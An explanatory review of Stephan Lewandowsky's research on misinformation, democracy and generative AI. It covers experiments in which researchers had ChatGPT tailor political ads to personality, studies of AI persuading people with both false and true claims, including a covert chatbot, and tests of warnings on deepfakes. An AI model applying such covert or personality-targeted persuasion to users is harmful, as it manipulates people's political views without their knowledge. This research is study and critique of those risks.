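# Stephan Lewandowsky on generative AI, misinformation and democratic discourse

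## Why Lewandowsky thinks false information harms democracy

Stephan Lewandowsky is a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol who studies why people believe false information, why they hold on to it, and how this affects democratic politics. His recent work also covers generative AI, software that creates text, images and video on request and can cheaply produce false or personally tailored political messages. His worry about AI builds on his earlier argument about falsehood in general, which he developed from laboratory research on memory.

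Lewandowsky writes computer simulations of memory and decision-making, and then became interested in how people update their memories when something they believe turns out to be false, according to his University of Bristol staff profile, *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky*. He did much of the early work at the University of Western Australia and moved to the UK in 2013, according to CREST, a British centre for security research. He has advised European policymakers for years. The British Academy's *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky FBA*, published when he was elected a Fellow in 2026, lists him as first author of a 2020 EU report that helped shape the EU's digital laws, and as co-leader of the more recent "Fractured Reality".

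In this field, misinformation means false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads knowingly in order to deceive. The distinction matters for law and for blame, but much less for the person who receives the information, because memory processes an honest mistake and a lie in the same way.

### What a correction leaves behind

The continued influence effect drew Lewandowsky into the subject. People keep relying on information after they have learned, and accepted, that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 Michigan undergraduates a booklet of 13 short messages about an investigation into a warehouse fire. Two groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group then read in the sixth message that the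 closet had been empty, and the other read this in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Later the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

Students who read the late correction still referred to the paint and gas 2.7 times on average, compared with 3.5 times for those who read the immediate correction and 1.0 for the control group. The difference between the two correction groups was too small to be reliable. Forgetting does not explain the continued references, because everyone in the late group and about 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction. It is also unlikely that the students drew conclusions from the false message early on and failed to revise them all later, since the immediate group had almost no time to draw any. They seem to have returned to the discredited explanation involving the closet when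 they needed a cause for the fire. The experiment had no group that read the false message without a correction, so it could not measure how much the correction helped.

Twenty years later Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, reviewed the many studies that had followed and put a ceiling on it: a retraction at most halves the number of references to the false information, and in some studies it achieved nothing. They set out several explanations. People may build a mental model of an event, and a retraction knocks a hole in it that they would rather fill with a wrong cause than leave open. Or memory may store the claim with a "not true" tag that comes loose, particularly in old age or when attention is elsewhere. The first explanation has a practical consequence with good support, which is that a correction works far better if it supplies another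 cause. Tell readers that investigators found arson materials and the influence of the paint and gas can disappear. (The review also warned that corrections may backfire by repeating the myth. Later research has not found this to be the usual result.)

The effect has limits. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence that retracted allegations continue to affect impressions of a person, possibly because an isolated allegation doesn't explain anything the way gas cylinders explain an explosion. This matters for politics, where many falsehoods are about people. But the effect does appear outside the laboratory. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some 20% to 30% of Americans believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found there.

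### From false beliefs to a weaker democracy

Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky (2023), in *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making*, argue that false information harms democracy when it undermines two things citizens must know in common: that elections are fair, and that losing one does not rule out winning the next. This knowledge gives a losing party a reason to accept defeat and prepare for the next campaign, and a party that stops believing it has much less reason to hand over power. On this view, democracies can tolerate a fair amount of rumour and lying as long as citizens keep that shared knowledge.

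Lewandowsky and his co-authors use the 2020 American presidential election as their example. Arceneaux and Truex (2022) found that the share of Republicans who regarded the result as legitimate fell from nearly 75% on election day to about 40% a few days later, as Donald Trump stepped up his claim that the election was stolen. Sixty-two American courts rejected the lawsuits based on that claim, but almost 70% of Republican voters still doubted the result in the summer of 2023.

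Lewandowsky and colleagues also distinguish being misinformed from being ignorant, and think being misinformed is often worse. People who know they know nothing about a subject rely on rules of thumb, which work fairly well, and hold the resulting opinions loosely. But people tend to hold false beliefs with conviction. For example, those who reject climate science most vigorously also think they are the best informed about it.

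Such beliefs take hold easily, mostly because people accept what others tell them by default. Conversation would hardly be possible otherwise, and the habit serves people well because most speakers are honest most of the time. Doubt takes effort, and few people will make that effort for a topic they do not much care about. When people do check a claim, according to the 2012 review, they ask whether it fits what they already believe, whether the story is coherent, whether the source is credible, and whether other people believe it. People can easily misjudge the last of these. Weaver and colleagues (2007) had participants read the same statement several times from one person, and the more often they read it, the more widely they thought others shared the view.

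Trusting others by default is safe only as long as few people profit from abusing that trust, and Lewandowsky thinks social media have changed who profits. Platforms work in an attention economy, where they earn money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. Their algorithms therefore favour whatever keeps people engaged, which Kozyreva and colleagues say is often sensational news, outrage or conspiracy theory. False stories have an advantage because their writers can make them provocative without regard to what happened. This can occur even if nobody at the platform wants falsehood. Publishers profit as well, since advertisers spend an estimated $235 million a year on disinformation sites.

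### Two meanings of honesty

Political leaders can abuse trust too, and Lewandowsky tries to explain why voters so often forgive a politician whose falsehoods are obvious. PRODEMINFO, the European Research Council project he led, started from this question; its *Protecting the Democratic Information Space in Europe* gives the project's term as October 2021 to September 2026. According to *Tools to protect democracy from populism*, the entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, a populist may state a plain falsehood to show contempt for an "establishment" norm of accuracy, and so come across as an authentic champion of the people. If that is right, correcting the falsehood does not address the politician's appeal, because accuracy was never what the audience valued.

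People may call politicians honest because they say what the evidence supports, or because they say what they really think, even if they are wrong. Lewandowsky and his colleagues call these ways of talking "fact-speaking" and "belief-speaking". Jana Lasser, Lewandowsky and others (2023) measured both in tweets by members of the US Congress from 2011 to 2022. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking went with a drop of 12.8 points in the quality of the news sites they linked to, on the 100-point scale of the rating company NewsGuard. There was no such link among Democrats. So belief-speaking does not lead to bad sources by itself, and because the study was observational, it cannot establish that belief-speaking caused the drop among Republicans.

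Segun Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and others (2025) then turned to speeches in Congress, with a related measure called Evidence Minus Intuition, or EMI. It starts from two word lists, one with words such as "fact" and "proof", the other with words such as "feel" and "common sense". A language model turns every word into a vector, a string of numbers that places words of similar use close together. The researchers average the vectors of a speech and calculate how close the result lies to the average of each list. They standardise the two similarities, so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and subtract:

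EMI = z(similarity to evidence words) − z(similarity to intuition words)

A positive score means a leaning towards evidence. The average score in Congress has fallen since the mid-1970s, while polarisation and income inequality have risen and Congress has passed fewer laws. We cannot tell from these parallel trends alone which of them drives the others.

Germany offers a sharper test because the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) entered the federal parliament, the Bundestag, on a known date in 2017. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (August 2026), Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, scored 4.5 million tweets by more than 2,000 politicians and 59,170 Bundestag speeches from 2015 to 2025. Twitter withdrew academic access to its data in April 2023, which CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period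 1* describes as a problem for the whole project. The team obtained the later tweets under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to open public data to qualified researchers.

The average score of speeches fell from 0.205 in 2015–2019 to −0.147 in 2020–2025, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. On Twitter it fell from 0.027 to −0.035, a tiny drop that is statistically significant because there were so many tweets. The AfD scored far below the other established parties both in speeches and on Twitter, but the whole chamber's score dropped by 0.427 at the 2017 election, with no significant difference between left, centre and right. The drop remained when the researchers controlled for topic, so a shift towards discussing immigration does not explain it.

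EMI measures how politicians talk, not whether their claims are true, since a minister can mislead with statistics and a backbencher who says "I believe" may be right. The measure is also noisy. Given one passage that human raters found evidence-dominant and one that they did not, it ranks the pair correctly about 72% of the time, which is good enough for averages over thousands of speeches but not for judging any single one. Saleth and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the AfD caused the decline. They mention the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as rival explanations, but both came years after 2017 and can only help to explain the later decline. A better rival explanation for the 2017 drop is the return of the liberal FDP to the Bundestag at the same election, after four years out, because its speeches also average below zero. Saleth and colleagues also call the 2017 drop the most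 pronounced, but their own model gives a slightly larger one for 2025 (−0.490), though with little data after it.

### What digital media do to democracy

Speech analyses cannot show whether the online world as such is bad for democracy. In the broadest attempt to find out, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald, Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig’s 2022 systematic review covered 496 studies of digital media and politics from around the world. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and more exposure to news, often in autocracies and young democracies. It was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, and these links were stronger in established democracies. Kozyreva and colleagues also interpret the results as good effects intertwined with serious threats.

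Most of the 496 studies were correlational. If heavy users of social media trust their government less, social media may have eroded their trust, or distrustful people may have gone online to find news they liked better. Only a small subset used experiments or other designs that can separate these explanations. Kozyreva and colleagues explain that this matters for policy because changing the platforms will improve political life only if the platforms are part of the cause. The review also covers digital media in general, so not all the harms it describes are harms of misinformation.

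### Do the critics have a point?

Some researchers think that Lewandowsky's field has exaggerated the danger. Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi (2023) argued that misinformation is a small part of what people see online and that those who consume it mostly agreed with it already. Ceren Budak and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, added that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe that seeks it out.

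Researchers largely agree on the numbers. Kozyreva and colleagues themselves cite estimates that political misinformation makes up between 0.15% and 6% of people's news diet. They add that the share depends on where one looks, since in 2020 untrustworthy outlets drew 2.28% of web traffic to news sites but 13.97% of engagement with news outlets on Facebook. Ullrich Ecker, Lewandowsky and co-authors made a better point in their 2024 reply in *American Psychologist*, which was that the figures also depend on what one counts. Most low estimates count visits to unreliable websites, so they leave out a president who says on the evening news that his opponents stole an election. Falsehoods can also do harm when exposure is concentrated in a small group. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers in Indian WhatsApp groups incited at least 16 lynchings, in which 29 people died. Budak and colleagues would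 not dispute that, since they want more attention paid to the extremes, but their evidence does rule out the idea that the average citizen sees a large amount of fake news.

The philosopher Dan Williams raises a different objection. He argues that people who distrust institutions look for stories that justify their distrust, so false belief may be more a symptom of political trouble than a source of it. Lewandowsky's side can point to experiments in response. In one, exposure to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by more than 6 percentage points compared with factual information. Participants did not choose what to read, so prior distrust cannot explain the gap, although the experiment measured intentions rather than actual vaccinations. The collapse in Republicans' confidence in November 2020 also looks too fast to be the result of slow-growing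 distrust. But losing an election lowers people's trust in the result anyway, and Trump's claim persuaded voters who already trusted him, not his opponents. The experiments refute the view that misinformation is only a symptom, but they don't show how much of the damage it causes compared with whatever made people receptive to it.

Williams also objects to how misinformation is defined. He argues that there is little of it if the term covers only outright fabrications, but that if it covers everything misleading, including true facts chosen to give a false impression, it is everywhere, even in respectable newspapers and scientific papers, and there is no neutral expert to sort it. Lewandowsky can answer the first objection by using the broader definition, but that definition is open to this second objection.

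In another 2024 reply, he, Ecker and others conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that some disputes have no factual answer. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Critics called it racially biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants. Its maker answered that a given risk score meant the same for both groups. Both were right, so neither side was spreading misinformation. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect prediction can be fair in both senses. But they argue that other cases are clear, and that sometimes even the intent to mislead is clear. Tobacco companies knew of the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s and 1960s and kept disputing it in public.

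That is a good answer to anyone who says that falsehood can never be identified, and the claim of a stolen election is another clear case. It is a weaker answer to Williams, whose difficult cases contain no false sentence. Lewandowsky and his co-authors also cite software that distinguishes reliable from unreliable content with over 83% accuracy, but such software is trained on labels that people assigned, and Williams disputes whether those people drew the line in the right place.

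## How generative AI can fit political ads to personality

The political ads in Lewandowsky's experiments with generative AI are meant to work by suiting the reader's personality, and they need not contain anything false. Microtargeting means sending people different messages chosen or written to fit their personal characteristics. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could exploit voters' psychological weak points. The company, which closed in 2018, probably exaggerated, but software can infer personality from online traces. Youyou and colleagues (2015) found that a program given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged that person's personality more accurately than their spouse did.

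Writing a separate ad for each type of person used to be slow and expensive. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) argue that generative AI removes this obstacle, and they built what they call a "manipulation machine" to demonstrate it. How worrying the machine is depends on whether AI-written messages persuade people and whether fitting them to the individual makes them more persuasive, but evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

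### How the "manipulation machine" works

The machine targets openness to experience, one of the Big Five personality traits. People high in openness look for new experiences and like to examine themselves, while people low in openness are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional.

To target the trait, the researchers needed software that estimates what kind of reader a text will attract. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) had built it for *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, using data from Reddit, a discussion site where some communities post short stories and comment on them. They gave 1,105 users a personality questionnaire and trained a language model to predict their answers from their comments. They then used the model to estimate the personality of 10,050 other users, picked one story that each of these users had commented on favourably, and trained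 a second model to predict the user's estimated personality from the story alone. This second model can score any text by the openness of the people it is likely to appeal to.

The model's predictions are weak. For openness, they correlated at 0.15 with the estimated personalities and at 0.10 with questionnaire answers from 939 users, so they account for about 1% of the differences between people. But the model is better at picking out extreme texts. The team ran it on more than 1,500 political ads from Facebook and took 20 ads from the top tenth and 20 from the bottom tenth. Fifty British participants also judged the top ads to be higher in openness. The later experiments used the model to score ads and measured people's openness with a questionnaire, so they needed little more from the model than this ability to pick out extreme texts.

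Simchon and colleagues then gave GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT (February 2023) a definition of openness and real political ads. For each ad, they asked for one version that would appeal to people high in openness and another for people low in it. They also told ChatGPT to make the ad slightly more persuasive to its audience without overselling. When they scored the results with the Reddit-trained model, ChatGPT's high-openness ads came out half a standard deviation above its low-openness ads. For GPT-3 the gap was only 0.07 standard deviations, so it had barely tailored the ads. The researchers kept the ten pairs with the widest gap from each program.

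Finally, British participants saw ten ads laid out as Facebook posts and rated how persuasive each was on six items, scored from 1 to 5. They then answered 12 questions about their openness. In the AI studies, the researchers randomly assigned the version of each ad a person saw and later worked out how well it fit that person's personality. They did not choose ads based on participants' personalities in any of the studies.

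### The matching score

They measured the fit with a matching score, the absolute difference between a person's standardised openness and an ad's:

matching score = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

A matching score of zero is a perfect match. Suppose participants average 3.5 on the openness questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Ann scores 4.4, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and Ben scores 2.9, which is 1.0 below. Both see an ad whose text is 1.2 standard deviations above the average ad for openness. Ann's matching score is |1.5 − 1.2| = 0.3 and Ben's is |−1.0 − 1.2| = 2.2. The direction of a mismatch doesn't affect the score, so an ad that is too adventurous for Ben counts the same as one that is too staid for Ann by the same amount.

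The researchers then estimated how much ratings fell per unit of mismatch. They controlled for the person's and the ad's openness so that they would not mistake a generous rater or a popular ad for a good match. For real Facebook ads, the estimate was −0.07 in a study of 440 people and −0.08 in a repeat with 804. At −0.08, the poor fit puts Ben's expected rating about 0.15 points below Ann's.

The AI-written ads did less well. Each study had about 800 participants. The estimate for ChatGPT was −0.03 (p < 0.001). For GPT-3 it was −0.01 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), so Simchon and colleagues somewhat overstate the results when they write of "consistent efficacy across four studies".

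The ChatGPT figure is smaller but probably a better estimate of the effect of tailoring. The ten Facebook ads differed in subject as well as style, and openness tends to go with liberal politics, so an open-minded participant may have rated a high-openness ad well because they agreed with its cause. The two ads in each ChatGPT pair support the same cause and differ only in wording. The figure may also be smaller because ChatGPT was not very good at tailoring ads in early 2023, in which case a current model might do better.

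It is unclear whether the researchers preregistered the ChatGPT study, that is, recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. The paper lists it as preregistered and, in the next sentence, as not preregistered. One of the two mentions was probably meant to refer to the repeat study with Facebook ads, which is missing from the list. This matters because only the ChatGPT study found a statistically reliable matching effect for AI-written ads. The team also planned to sort ads into two classes but scored them on a continuous scale instead. It reports that the original analyses broadly agree.

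### Where the 2,490 people come from

Simchon and colleagues accept that a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale is very little, but argue that small effects add up when a campaign reaches millions. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted a person as persuaded if the rating crossed 3, the midpoint of the scale. Going from the median mismatch between people and ads to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people per 100,000, and going from the worst possible match to a perfect one persuaded 11,405 more.

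These figures do not count votes. Someone whose rating rises from 2.97 to 3.04 counts as persuaded, even though they may have agreed with the ad all along or may never vote. A much larger rise, from 1.5 to 2.5, does not count.

The figure also seems to describe the human-written ads. If openness follows a bell curve among both people and ads, the median mismatch is about 0.95, which lowers ratings by 0.076 points at the rate for Facebook ads and 0.029 at the rate for ChatGPT's. If ratings also centre on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1.2, removing the mismatch moves about 2,500 people per 100,000 above the midpoint for the Facebook ads and fewer than 1,000 for ChatGPT's. This rough calculation suggests that the figure is too high for the AI-written ads.

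### What a rating can tell us

All four studies measured perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people say a message is, and not whether their views or votes changed. Simchon and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that clicks, which some researchers prefer, suit the study of shopping better than the study of political ideas. They also cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. That is a fair reason to take the ratings seriously, but it leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained, and a tiny difference in ratings may not come with any difference in attitude. Measuring both is safer. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) recorded a persuasiveness rating and, separately, whether each person's attitude had moved towards the chatbot's position.

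In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but effects on attitudes did not reliably predict effects on behaviour.

The Bristol studies also covered only one trait, openness, and measured it from each person's questionnaire answers. A campaign would usually have to infer openness from online data, and each error would weaken the match between ad and person.

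### Does tailoring beat a good generic message?

The most serious gap in the Bristol evidence is that no participant saw an ad written to appeal to everybody. According to the paper's abstract, personalised ads are more effective than nonpersonalised ones, but the studies compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones. Ratings may differ because a good match attracts people or because a bad match puts them off. The difference matters because a campaign can avoid putting people off by sending everyone the same well-made message.

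*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in all, messages that ChatGPT had matched to psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage. Their software put participants' own demographic and political details into a GPT-4 prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a message for that person on the spot. Other participants received GPT-4's best generic message, or one tailored to details that were wrong for them. The researchers measured support for a policy position and compared it with a control group, in percentage points:

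| Issue | Tailored correctly | Generic | Tailored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from the generic ones (p = 0.226) or from the wrongly tailored ones. Messages based on nine personal attributes did no better than messages based on one.

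The NATO results show why tailored messages need to be compared with a generic one. The generic message beat both tailored messages, even though the correctly tailored one worked almost six times as well as the incorrectly tailored one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charity appeals. Falsely personalised messages did worse in both of its studies, while correctly personalised ones beat the generic appeal in only one.

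Microtargeting can work only if different people respond to different arguments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers dispute this assumption, but think most scholars accept that microtargeting works. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone. Alternatively, they say, GPT-4 may have misjudged what groups believe, or stereotyped them in ways that put readers off.

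Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had led the ChatGPT studies, objected in a letter that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that researchers should expect a null result when they use "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that the personalisation was slight but say they never claimed that it cannot work. They answer that age, race and party strongly shape political opinion, and that campaigns have such data, unlike personality scores. They add that they measured attitude change directly, which several of the studies cited against them, including the Bristol one, did not.

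The Bristol result on openness still stands, because a test of demographic targeting cannot refute it. But if tailoring needs psychological data that campaigns seldom hold, it is less of a threat to elections than the phrase "manipulation machine" suggests. Teeny still thinks that AI has "changed the game", as he told Kellogg Insight in *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, because it makes tailored messages so cheap to produce. AI does lower the cost, but that does not make tailored messages more persuasive than a generic one.

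In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in the United States with two experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on politics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 argued against what most participants already thought. Some participants read a generic message, others read a message based on traits such as their age, religion, income and party, and two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model. Attitudes generally shifted by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the single generic message. The ChatGPT effect in Bristol comes to less than 1% of the rating scale for a typical mismatch. The US experiments could detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so an advantage as small as the one in Bristol could have gone undetected.

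Among studies that properly compare targeted messages with generic ones, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence for microtargeting. They found a significant advantage on some issues but not others. They first tested messages on people, then used machine learning to work out which message suited which group, rather than having a language model guess. A campaign that can afford such testing may well gain something from targeting.

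This also affects the argument from scale. A small effect adds up across millions of voters only if tailored ads work better than the generic message the campaign would otherwise have sent, which can reach millions just as easily. The advantage may also not last. Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, wonders whether people will adapt once tailored ads become normal.

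### How persuasive AI is without tailoring

It is now much easier to answer whether AI persuades at all. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The persuaders tried to change the views of people in Britain, mostly on policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with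 a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as canvassers did.

The researchers told the models to persuade with information and gave them no instructions about personality. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. An ordinary AI reply was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limited AI could still respond to what each person said, so that ability alone does not explain the advantage.

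False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people mostly failed to notice which were which. For someone with Lewandowsky's concerns, this is more troubling than any finding about openness, because a campaign that wanted to mislead voters would not need to know their personalities.

Most of the effect wore off, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study and typically chatted for 14 minutes, which is more attention than most voters give a political message.

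Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who have not set out to have an argument. They gave 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument.

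A targeted ad has the same difficulty, since nobody asked for it and most people scroll past. The comparison is loose because an ad doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up in conversation, and the experiment did not test tailoring to personality. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that small, unnoticed influences will add up to large ones if they continue long enough.

There is little evidence from actual campaigns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in politics as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a study. Their scepticism is reasonable, but covert operations are unlikely to publish their results, and Hackenburg and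 colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

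## Whether warnings and training protect people from AI-made persuasion

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video that shows someone saying or doing something they did not say or do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires anyone who uses AI to make such a video, or a similar image or audio recording, to disclose that it is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) point out in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that such rules rest on an often unstated assumption that people can disregard a deepfake once they know what it is. Experiments on the continued influence effect give reason to doubt this, because information kept influencing people who knew it was false. Lewandowsky's group has therefore tested several transparency warnings, which are notices that content is AI-made, fake or targeted at the person seeing it.

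### A pop-up on targeted ads

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) recruited people whose openness was in the top or bottom 30% and showed each of them 15 political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. AI had not written the ads, but the language model from the group's earlier targeting studies had classified ten of them as matching the person's openness and five as not matching. On five of the ten matching ads, a pop-up covered the text until the participant closed it. In the last two studies, the pop-up said that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably because of microtargeting.

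Participants rated persuasiveness from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| Study | Participants | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Targeted ads kept an advantage in every study, so the paper's title is right. But Carrella and colleagues' data do not support their further conclusion that the warning had no meaningful effect. In Study 2b, they estimated the advantage of targeting at 0.171 and the effect of the warning at −0.063. The warning therefore removed over a third of the advantage, and its effect was narrowly statistically significant.

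They dismiss this result because of an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The test requires a range of effects that count as negligible, and they used their software's default of a tenth of a standard deviation, or ±0.126 points. A change that size would remove nearly three-quarters of the targeting advantage in Study 2b, though the range may be sensible for larger effects. They also had not preregistered the test. Their power calculations have a similar problem. The studies could reliably detect a 5% fall in ratings, but that is about 0.14 points, almost the entire advantage in Study 2a.

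If we average the three studies, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, the warning lowers ratings by about 0.04 points and targeting raises them by about 0.18. On this rough calculation, the pop-up warning protected people poorly, removing only about a quarter of the advantage from targeting.

People may also have had no good reason to change their ratings, since an ad can suit someone's personality and still make a good case. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad was right for them. Participants also knew that the information about their personality came from a questionnaire they had willingly filled in. Kim, Barasz and John (2019) found that ads become less effective when people learn that the advertiser used data from other websites or inferred information about them from their behaviour, so a warning about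 those practices might have more effect.

Carrella and colleagues also mention the "acceptability gap". Lewandowsky helped run a 2019 survey of about 3,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States, in which between 64% and 75% of respondents in each country found personalised services more acceptable than the collection of the personal data those services need. People who like relevant content may disregard a notice about how it reached them. This explanation fits film recommendations well, but it fits political ads less well because 61% of the German and British respondents and 51% of the Americans called personalising those ads unacceptable.

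### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Deepfakes test the assumption better, because a confession that never happened is no evidence of guilt. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky randomly assigned 275 Americans to seven groups and showed them a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different man's face on the actor's body. A control group saw the real recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

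Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that someone had identified and flagged this video as a deepfake. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with zero labelled "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.29, and the others averaged:

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
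| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points. The warning removed 1.52 of the 2.43 points, or about 63% of the effect. This figure is imprecise because each of the two deepfake groups had fewer than 40 people, but it is much larger than any effect the pop-up had with targeted ads.

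The average doesn't show that some people dismissed the video and others did not. In the second experiment, 47% of those who got the specific warning judged Carter guilty because of what they had seen in the deepfake, compared with 10% of the control group. In the first experiment, with 175 people, the figures were 53% and 12%. The third experiment, which had 223 British participants and no control group of this kind, used a different video, in which an AI-generated vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Of the warned participants, 56% believed her confession. Clark and Lewandowsky write that most participants relied on the deepfake despite the warning, which is true of the first and third experiments but not quite of the second.

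To check whether the video influenced people only because they didn't believe the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who had seen a warning and said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of them still used the video to conclude that the person was guilty. But these groups were small (52, 47 and 30 people), and the researchers counted "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" all as believing that the video was fake. Someone who thinks a video is only maybe fake has some reason to think that the person in it is maybe guilty.

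Warnings also damaged trust in the real video. The general warning lowered Carter's guilt rating by 0.69 points when his confession was genuine, although it did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. Flagging the real video as a deepfake persuaded some people that it was one. A politician caught on camera could exploit such doubts by calling the footage fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings and flagging a video only when it is certain to be a deepfake.

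The invented scenarios are a more serious weakness. Participants had to judge a fictional man from a fictional deepfake, and some may have treated the video as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people often make moral judgements about film characters. People do, but they condemn a villain even though they know the film is made up, and participants may have judged Carter the same way. The researchers accept that they cannot rule this out, though they found no sign of such confusion in participants' written explanations.

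Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, avoided this difficulty by using misleading AI images that had circulated on social media. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, labels lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and the label "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, the largest drop (0.34) came from a label that gave the image's AI origin and also warned that it could mislead people. Labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. The AI Act requires disclosure only of artificial origin, so it may omit the more useful information, which is that the content could mislead people.

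### Attacking the witness

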